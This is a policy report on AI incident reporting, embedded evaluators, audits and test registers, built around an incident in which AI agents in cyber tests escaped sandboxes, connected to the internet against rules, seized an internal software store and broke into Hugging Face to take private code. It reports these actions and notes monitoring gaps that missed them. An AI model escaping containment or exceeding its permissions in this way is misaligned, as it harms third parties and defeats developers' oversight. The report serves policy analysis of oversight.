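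The EU's rules fit this incident better. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes harm, such as serious harm to property, so an intrusion that did little lasting damage probably would not qualify. But the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, expressly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that the code's incident reporting applies across a model's whole life cycle, even if the developer never releases the model. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on July 20, so on this reading it owed the AI Office an initial report by July 25.

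OpenAI could raise two objections. The code doesn't clearly separate serious breaches from minor ones, so OpenAI could call this one minor, though that would be hard to defend for an attack that gained full control of a server and took private code. It could also argue that the research model behind most of the attack was never on the European market, but this would not help much because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. The AI Office keeps such reports confidential, so the public might not know whether OpenAI had filed one.

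Five days from awareness is a short deadline, but in this case the report would still have come after the attack. The American and European definitions don't clearly cover the signs inside OpenAI in May and June, such as the message board and the forbidden internet access, though the word "deceptive" might apply to them.

### Models that stay inside the company

Much of the law on frontier AI is still written for companies that develop a product, test it and then sell it. Kwon and Casper examined how far the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill cover models that a developer uses only internally. They published their analysis in January 2026, six months before such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

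Both state laws require a developer to describe in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". Neither defines "extensively", so the scope of the requirement is unclear. The word could refer to the number of staff using the model, the amount of computing, or how much the company relies on the model's work. The phrase "large-scale internal deployment" caused a similar problem in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

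In Europe, the Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the market. Kwon and Casper think it would still cover most internal models, because a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) treats a model as marketed once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but it also provides that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties by themselves. It remains difficult to determine whether the Act covers a research model that a company uses only for tests.

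Another gap is the timing of assessments. A regulator can ask for a new assessment with each version of a product, but a company can retrain an internal model every day, give it new tools, or connect it to other models. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February. By March it may be able to do considerably more, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. The EU's code is better here because it requires an updated assessment after a material change, such as access to more tools. But under all of these rules, the developer decides what is material.

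The third gap is that regulators can't tell what information they are missing. Customers, journalists and academics can test a public model and complain about it, but no one outside the company can do this for an internal one. Both states receive summaries rather than the underlying evaluation data, and they have no independent way to check those summaries. New York's register will at least list developers, though not their models. In the EU, the detailed Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly gets the framework, which describes the company's general approach. The proposed federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

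This analysis has held up well, and it explains why no state official knew about OpenAI's research model, but it doesn't fully explain why the attack went unreported. SB 53's incident rules apply to models in internal use, and even the short form includes a question about internal use. On the state's reading, the Hugging Face attack fell outside the rules because they require injury, huge damage or a particular kind of deception. A similar attack could therefore go unreported even if a legislature closed all three of Kwon and Casper's gaps.

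They also acknowledge that the ways to fix the gaps have drawbacks. A law could cover any model that does important work or has access to sensitive systems, but regulators would find this hard to verify. It could instead use a fixed threshold, such as the total computing power a company uses to run a model internally. That is easier to check, but it could miss a dangerous model that runs rarely and cover a harmless one that runs all day.

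### Proposals for better incident reports

On August 21, OpenAI's global affairs team called for SB 53 to be strengthened to cover models in training or evaluation, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

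The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took private code. But the passage that Engadget quotes calls for monitoring and doesn't mention reports to the state. OpenAI's own monitoring had already raised an alert in June, so a duty to monitor would have added little unless OpenAI also had to report the result to someone outside the company. The proposal also focuses on harm to third parties, so it might not cover agents that take over a company's internal software store, even though a warning would have been most useful at that stage.

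State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 required incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and its definition of an incident included a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested. Wiener is probably right, but the event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made some of the same arguments.

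The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill dated July 22, 2026, takes the simplest approach. It keeps the four categories of reportable incident but removes the injury condition from two of them, so any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights counts. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify. The agents' first connections to the internet in May might also qualify, depending on what "loss of control" means, since the bill's list of definitions omits the phrase.

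A lower threshold means more reports for the state to sort. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how the state sorts incident information among the choices that will shape California's approach for years. It recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and that government bodies be able to verify what companies tell them. The report says companies should be able to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical expertise, as long as they disclose the evidence. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, which will sort the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

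Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm results, as well as events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures. A developer could send a simple notice first and a full account later, so that reporting doesn't distract it during an emergency. Less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports. Regulators could adjust the list by rule as they learned which events were informative.

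They also say a useful report would describe the sandbox, the instructions the model received, how the company detected the breach and how long that took, and whether anything similar had happened before. SB 53's "short and plain statement" need not include any of this. In July, an honest answer about earlier incidents would have told California about the events of May and June several weeks before the public heard of them.

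Trivial reports probably wouldn't overwhelm officials. OpenAI counted more than 80 incidents, and even if every major developer had a similar number, a small office could read a few hundred short notices a year and follow up on the worrying ones. A greater danger is that companies would look less hard for incidents if each one brought bad publicity. Arnold and Llerena would reduce this danger by letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, and by setting minimum requirements for the assessments that uncover incidents.

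Reports also need to reach people who can use them. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government should see state reports about national security risks, because states often lack the expertise to act on them. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. American officials could therefore learn from the Commission about an incident at an American company, which would be roundabout but better than waiting for press coverage.

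### The federal duty that ended in 2025

For a little over a year, the United States government could legally require developers to report test results during development. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, very powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which California later adopted.

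Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. These included tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, or copy itself. The order required this information "on an ongoing basis" and didn't tie the reports to a model's release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

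This duty would have applied to OpenAI's research model, assuming it was large enough, whether or not the company meant to sell it. Commerce would probably have known that the model existed and how well it could hack. But the order did not require developers to report accidents, and because reports were quarterly, officials might have received the spring results around the time of the attack. No current federal law replaces the order. CAISI's voluntary agreements let the government run its own tests, which is better in some ways, but a developer can withhold its internal results.

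### China's filing before launch

China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, expects the company to finish its generative AI filing before it opens the service. The filing works much like a licence because officials can ask for changes and delay the launch.

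The company submits standardised test results and documents about its training data and safety measures. The technical standard behind the filing lists 31 risks. Most concern what a model might write, such as content that endangers state security, discriminates against people or infringes their rights. A regulator could learn a lot from these tests about whether a chatbot will produce forbidden text, but very little about whether an agent will break out of its sandbox.

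China's regulator can in practice hold back a public launch until the paperwork is complete, which no American or European official can do under the reporting rules described above. But China's rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a research model that its developer never meant to release would need no filing.

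## Evaluators and auditors working inside the companies

A regulator who receives a developer's report usually has no way to check it. One way to address this is an embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company, normally in its offices and on company laptops. They can test live systems, question staff, and read logs and incident reports.

An ordinary evaluation gives outsiders much less access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had API access to the final model and to a version without safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. On June 26, the day the post came out, agents in OpenAI's own tests took administrator control of the company's internal software store. METR had no way of seeing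 this.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the Hugging Face incident, which no test of a final checkpoint could have caught.

Accurate company figures can also mislead. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests behind the Hugging Face attack. Someone with access to the monitoring system could have checked which tests it covered.

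### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring for misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. The employee found several gaps that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company fixed one in less than 24 hours. METR called another "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

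This was a good result for three weeks' work by one person, but the work covered only some of the monitoring. METR's public account doesn't mention any check on whether staff reviewed alerts and acted on them. At OpenAI in June, the monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the run continue. An assessment that covered only the monitors would have missed that problem.

The second assessment began after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, went to OpenAI's offices at the end of July for a planned two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail.

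On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity. For the third, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits.

The team could not query the research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could ask for data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems.

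OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the parties agreed on seven questions covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement left out the activity in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. So the independent investigators could explain the agents' behaviour fairly well, but not why weeks of warnings had failed to stop the tests, which a regulator would probably care about more.

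There was also too much for the investigators to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work. They saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from what the report explicitly notes. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, which shows that an evaluator can feel pressure to keep a company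 happy even without a fee.

### Choosing the terms

An assessment's terms largely determine whether it could give an early warning. Charnock and colleagues review the main options for these terms in their GovAI paper, and several matter a great deal for late-stage testing.

Evaluators can get information from documents, staff and live systems. With documents alone, they depend on what the company wrote down and chose to hand over. Interviews can show what staff actually do when an alert arrives, although people may censor themselves in front of an outsider. With live access, evaluators can tell a capable model to try to escape from a real sandbox, then see whether anyone notices. Charnock and colleagues recommend access equal to that of comparable internal staff. If the company refuses a request for more, it should give the evaluator a specific reason.

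As far as they knew, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of sandboxes and agents' permissions, the controls that failed in July. METR has shown that outsiders can find faults in a company's monitoring, but it is still unclear whether they could find a hole in a sandbox before a model does.

An assessment can run for a fixed period, continue until the evaluators have answered their questions, or never stop. A fixed period is the easiest to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time and have a reason to ignore anything unexpected they find near the end. A flexible period solves most of that but makes costs unpredictable. Both leave a gap before the next visit. Anthropic was releasing a model every month or two in early 2026, so a gap of three months could be long enough to miss the testing of an entire model. Charnock and colleagues think the pace of progress already justifies continuous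 assessment.

If evaluators can't be on site all the time, someone has to decide when they visit. Leaving this to the developer is simple, but it may prefer to invite them when it expects a good result. Regularly scheduled visits remove that choice but give staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which nuclear safeguards inspectors and food inspectors use, would show more of the company's ordinary practice. They are harder to arrange at an AI company, where evaluators may need vetting, special devices and supervision.

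An agreement could also name events that bring the evaluators in, such as a large jump in capability, a change to the monitoring, or the failure of a safety control. This would send the few available evaluators where they are most useful. But only the company can see most of these events, so the evaluators would depend on it to tell them, and some of the events would come after the harm. For late-stage testing, a better trigger might be the start of any cyber test with the safeguards off, because the company always knows about that in advance and nobody has to judge how serious it is.

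The options for publication range from silence to a detailed report. A bare statement that a review took place may mislead readers, who could mistake participation for a pass. A summary gives the findings without much of the evidence. Near misses are among the most valuable findings for early warning, but the developer may press the evaluator to leave one out of the summary because nobody was hurt. A detailed report lets outsiders check the reasoning, but it takes longer to clear and carries more risk of exposing a weakness. Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings altogether, which would leave the public knowing only that a review took place.

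Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, with editorial control for the evaluator and only narrow redaction rights for the developer. This would greatly improve accountability, but it would do little about a dangerous test already under way. Evaluators need someone they can contact while such a test is running.

METR's public report on its Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused to fix a flaw. Evaluators could take their concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, but that person might lack the authority to stop a test or have reasons to play down the problem. They could also go to a board or similar oversight body, which can overrule management if it is independent enough and has real power. Finally, they could tell a government body, which may be able to investigate or demand changes.

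Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the senior employee and the board. They would add government later, for particularly serious concerns that the company's governance has failed to resolve. They worry that developers would refuse voluntary assessments if evaluators could report them to officials, and some developers probably would. But under this design a regulator would hear of a dangerous test only after the company had been told and had failed to act, and by then an agent could have been on the internet for days. Individual evaluators would keep any legal whistleblowing rights they have, which helps a little.

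### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier auditing, in which auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Either an embedded team or auditors who visit occasionally could do this work.

An announcement that a company has passed an independent audit could mean almost anything. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

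- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak to the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
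- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust, but auditors don't yet have the technical methods or the organisation to do it.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

In its investigation at OpenAI, METR saw far more than most outside testers do, but it took OpenAI's word on some important points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign that they weren't. OpenAI also attested that nothing critical to the incident had happened between June 26 and July 6, a period from which METR saw only one transcript. There is no evidence that OpenAI misled anyone, but the investigation might not have caught it if it had.

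Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change. This would suit test environments well. OpenAI repaired its internal software store in early July, and agents got out through a different flaw within days, so a certificate from June would have been out of date by the time of the attack.

Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory. Annual audits under SB 315 begin in 2028, and a developer can't abandon them as it could a voluntary pledge.

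However, the Illinois audit will be a weak source of early warning. A year is a long gap between audits, and whether a company has complied with the law is a narrower question than whether its tests are safe. The developer also hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, finding alternatives to payment by the company under audit, and creating a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms.

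The EU's code of practice sometimes requires external evaluators, who must be independent and "adequately qualified". But their task is to evaluate models, so a company could probably meet the requirement by giving them API access. They might never see the sandbox where the company runs its own, more dangerous tests.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

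1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
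4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

This structure is sensible because it covers training, so oversight starts before a release, and because the outside auditor can report to the board, which METR apparently could not do in its first assessment.

The accord leaves almost everything that would make it work to the companies. It runs to two pages and creates no new regulatory requirements. In Mascellino's account, it sets no minimum level of access, no schedule, and no duty to publish anything. None of the four layers includes a report to the government. A company could hire a friendly auditor for a short visit, send the findings to its board, and say it had kept its promise.

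Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, however, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### What the companies had done by December

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord asks for. In September, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. On September 12, Sam Altman pledged employee-level access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

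Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the details. Six researchers have laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

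METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish freely. When Anthropic announces an outside evaluator, readers therefore need to know its tier to judge how much information it gets and whether it can publish freely.

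OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI wrote that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. It presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it didn't mention the pledge. His criticism seems fair, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen access later.

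METR's part of the programme is the most relevant to oversight before release. OpenAI intends to let METR look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. It could notice a problem well before late-stage testing, but only in that run.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer's intentions, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unflattering.

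One potentially important term bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The term protects OpenAI against gossip, but it could also hold back early warnings, which often start as something a worried engineer mentions to a colleague.

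| Began in 2026 | Host | Evaluators | Length | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR employee | Three weeks | Could redact sensitive information |
| July | OpenAI | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six days | Could redact any non-public information beyond scope and terms |
| By October | OpenAI | One from METR, one from Redwood | Three weeks | Unknown |
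| October | Anthropic | Six from METR | Ongoing | Can request redactions in narrow categories, with no veto |
| November | OpenAI | Six from Apollo | Four months | Can request redactions of confidential information, and must attest to some staff accounts |

The third row is a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. By early November, METR had also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing from the new embedded team. Apollo's four months run into 2027. By December, both companies had let evaluators in on better terms than in the summer, but there was still very little published work to judge the new arrangements by.

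### Secrets, lawsuits and a shortage of people

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about having outsiders on site. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unannounced model or learn engineering methods that would help a rival. Inspectors in other industries already manage similar risks. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. International nuclear inspectors keep to agreed points within a site, and the host country can send someone with them. AI companies can log what evaluators do and stop them from taking copies away.

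Working on site may even be safer than working remotely. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, and the key was only for public models, but a company would still have reason to keep its secrets on its own machines. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer's own employees can often leave for a competitor, while an evaluator could agree to wait before joining one. The need for secrecy justifies careful terms but doesn't seem a good reason to keep evaluators out.

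Legal exposure is harder to deal with. An evaluator's notes may become evidence. After a breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on it. With California suing OpenAI over its tests, every developer's lawyers will have thought about this. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the company of a legal demand, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material, but a court may refuse to grant it.

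Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept the risk, since an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would be pointless. They are right, but voluntary assessments create evidence only against the companies that agree to them. That is a good argument for requiring every company to be assessed.

There is also a shortage of people who can do the work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. At OpenAI, three investigators had to hand most of their reading to an unreliable model, which suggests that his concern is reasonable.

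Money is less of a constraint than it was. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Evaluators can also save time with standard contracts and shared methods. But experienced people take longer to find than money, and placing researchers inside companies leaves fewer to run ordinary pre-release tests.

A small team can still be useful. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Nobody expects them to check everything, but they can inspect a sample, follow up on anything unusual, and call for help from the rest of the agency. However, an AI company changes much faster than a nuclear plant, and METR has no large agency behind it. Six people could probably watch one high-risk activity closely, such as cyber tests with safeguards off, but they could not watch a whole company.

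### Keeping evaluators independent

People who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to see things the company's way, or hope for a job there. Regulators have long dealt with this problem. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Nuclear inspection and financial auditing also have rules on rotation and cooling-off periods. With rotation, each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems again, and there may not always be enough qualified people to do it. An easier safeguard is to have the evaluators' colleagues who don't work on site review the findings.

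Commercial ties are a more immediate problem. Before the METR announcement, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the assessment directly. A group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of arrangement. Accenture may do honest work, but a critical report could damage a business relationship worth far more to the firm than the assessment.

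The main audience for Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as outside oversight.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still depends on the companies for access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The comparison holds for practical arrangements such as desks and laptops, but bank examiners, like resident nuclear inspectors, work for the government. A bank can't remove its examiners when an agreement expires, and they report what they find to a regulator with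 legal powers. METR's researchers are at Anthropic because the company invited them, and no published term of the arrangement requires them to tell a regulator what they find.

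## Test registers, stopping rules and monitoring boards

Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products and want the tests to succeed. But outsiders learn a good deal about a drug trial before it ends. The company registers the trial, follows a written protocol, and must report certain dangers to the regulator within days. In riskier trials, an independent board often reviews the data as it comes in and can recommend stopping the trial. No law requires all of this for late-stage AI testing, though most of it could be adapted.

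### How outsiders follow a drug trial

Registration records what a company plans to do before anyone knows the results. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the US National Library of Medicine, lists privately and publicly funded studies, though a listing doesn't mean the government has evaluated the study. Carro, Burnell and colleagues write in *PREP-Eval* that most jurisdictions require companies to register a trial's methods and analysis plan and get them approved in advance. Before such rules, they write, drug developers often hid or played down evidence that a drug didn't work or had side effects. They also cite research in which advance registration tended to reduce false positives, which is fairly modest support. A company can still leave out a bad result, but anyone who compares the plan with the published paper can see that something is missing.

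The board is usually called a data monitoring committee. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how one works. The company appoints and pays the members, but they should have no other financial tie to it and no other part in running the trial. While the trial is under way, they are often the only people who can compare patients on the drug with those who aren't. A charter, ideally agreed before the first patient enrols, sets out when they meet, what data they see and what they can recommend.

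The committee usually needs less proof to recommend stopping a trial for harm than for benefit, but checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. The company decides whether to follow the recommendation, and it must promptly tell the FDA if it ends a trial over safety. US rules require a committee only for some emergency research without patients' consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness.

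eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the federal rule for drugs under investigation, sets deadlines for reporting dangers. Once a company decides that an event qualifies, it has 15 calendar days to notify the FDA and every investigator testing the drug. For an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, the company has seven days from when it first receives the information, so deliberating doesn't extend the deadline.

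A suspected reaction generally qualifies if it is serious and unexpected, and there is evidence that the drug caused it. "Unexpected" means that the company's brochure for investigators doesn't list the reaction or lists only a milder form. Laboratory and animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people also qualify. Each report must identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse them together. Filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm.

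### Adapting the system to AI tests

The definition of "unexpected" may be the most useful part to borrow. Before a test, a developer could list the behaviour it expects, then report anything serious that isn't on the list. This rule is an illustration, not an existing proposal, and someone would have to define "serious". But it would avoid the injury conditions in the American AI laws. OpenAI would probably have had to report the message board its agents built in May although nobody was hurt, just as a worrying laboratory result must be reported before any patient falls ill. A duty to analyse similar events together would also have given OpenAI a reason to connect the June alert with what staff saw in May.

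Stopping rules would help with decisions like the one on June 27, when on-call staff let the run continue. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules to those of stock exchanges, which halt trading at a level fixed in advance so that nobody has to decide in a panic. A rule that any unauthorised internet connection ends the run would have taken the decision away from on-call staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to show that the stop has been used or tested under independent observation, or to admit that it hasn't.

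*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends something similar for studies with human participants. It calls for numerical thresholds that trigger a review or a pause, and a timestamped log of decisions about data quality. The guidelines aim mainly to protect the data, but a developer could use the same method for containment.

A monitoring board would suit some AI risks better than others. The FDA notes in its guidance that a company's own safety team may be able to spot a danger from one event if the cause is clear. A board matters more when the harm also occurs without the drug, because someone then has to compare rates. If an AI agent gets onto the open internet, that single event is enough to show the danger, so a fixed rule should stop it at once. A board would be more useful for a slow trend, such as a model guessing passwords more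 often from one checkpoint to the next.

Most late-stage AI testing is also too short for a board that meets every few months. For short clinical trials, the FDA suggests planned pauses before raising the dose, or an independent monitor who can act faster. The equivalent in an AI test might be a pause before staff switch off another safeguard or give the model new tools.

### Proposals to register AI tests

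PREP-Eval is the fullest proposal for registering AI tests in advance. Evaluators set their goals, write a plan, register it, and later document and justify any departures. Carro and colleagues, two of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, complain that developers explain very little in recent system cards about why they chose particular benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out. They intend the protocol for frontier developers, oversight bodies, and small and medium-sized teams, and expect it to be particularly valuable to those teams. But a registered plan and a later report would not by themselves let a regulator follow a test in progress.

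Other proposals cover parts of the problem:

- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives full credit only if the developer registered in advance which results would change its conclusion. It can do this publicly or with a credible third party. This would partly answer thezvi's complaint that outsiders can't tell what result would have changed a threshold decision.
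- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a developer ran a test on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and for a timeline of who received the results and when.
- *AI Model Registries* (2024) would make developers share the results of whatever tests they ran, without prescribing any.
- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would have high-risk organisations register their research plans with an authority, which could screen them automatically. It concedes that the effects of research are hard to predict.

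A register also needs protection against later editing. The usual method is a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding page by the developer of one such tool, describes an evaluator writing down nine details, including the threshold, and hashing them before a test. An independent service adds a timestamp, so anyone can later check that the evaluator set the threshold before the run.

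The tool's developer is seeking funding and customers, but is unusually frank that the tool proves only when someone set the threshold, not whether the result is correct. It had not closed a deal for a paid pilot by late August. The developer read 29 case studies from a Singapore programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in only three.

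Adoption elsewhere looks no better. Manifund also reports that the *Evaluation Cards* project found its preregistration field filled in for none of 635 benchmarks. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a format for testing AI agents, still produces unsigned reports, so anyone handling them could edit them, though its developers plan to add signatures. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a log in which anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. This design is already used for website security certificates, so the technology isn't the obstacle.

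### A sample register entry

The entry below, the company Larkfield and its model Osprey 3 are all invented. The registered thresholds come from *STREAM*, the record of deviations comes from PREP-Eval, and the field for a named decision-maker comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues. The containment fields and the layout are illustrative. Larkfield files the second column before testing starts and must log each change within a day.

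| Field | Registered March 1 | Changes logged during testing | Closed March 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Checkpoint 41, without refusal training, with a hash of its weights | None | Larkfield will release checkpoint 44 |
| Test A, writing browser exploits | 200 trials | None | 68% success |
| Threshold for test A | 60% puts the model in the high-risk tier | Raised to 75% on March 10, after 120 trials | Not crossed |
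| Test B, attacking a simulated network | 12 scenarios | Dropped March 8, "simulator unstable" | No result |
| Test C, escaping a sandbox | 500 scenarios | Cut to 310 on March 11 | Six escapes into a monitored outer layer |
| Containment | No route to the internet, read-only software store | Store made writable March 5 | One agent reached the internet March 6 |
| Stopping rule | Halt all runs at the first outside connection | None | Halted after 22 minutes, resumed March 7 |
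| Dates | March 2 to March 23 | End moved to March 14 on March 11 | Ended March 14 |
| Decision | Head of safety decides after March 23 | Brought forward to March 16 | Lower-risk tier, release approved, one written objection |

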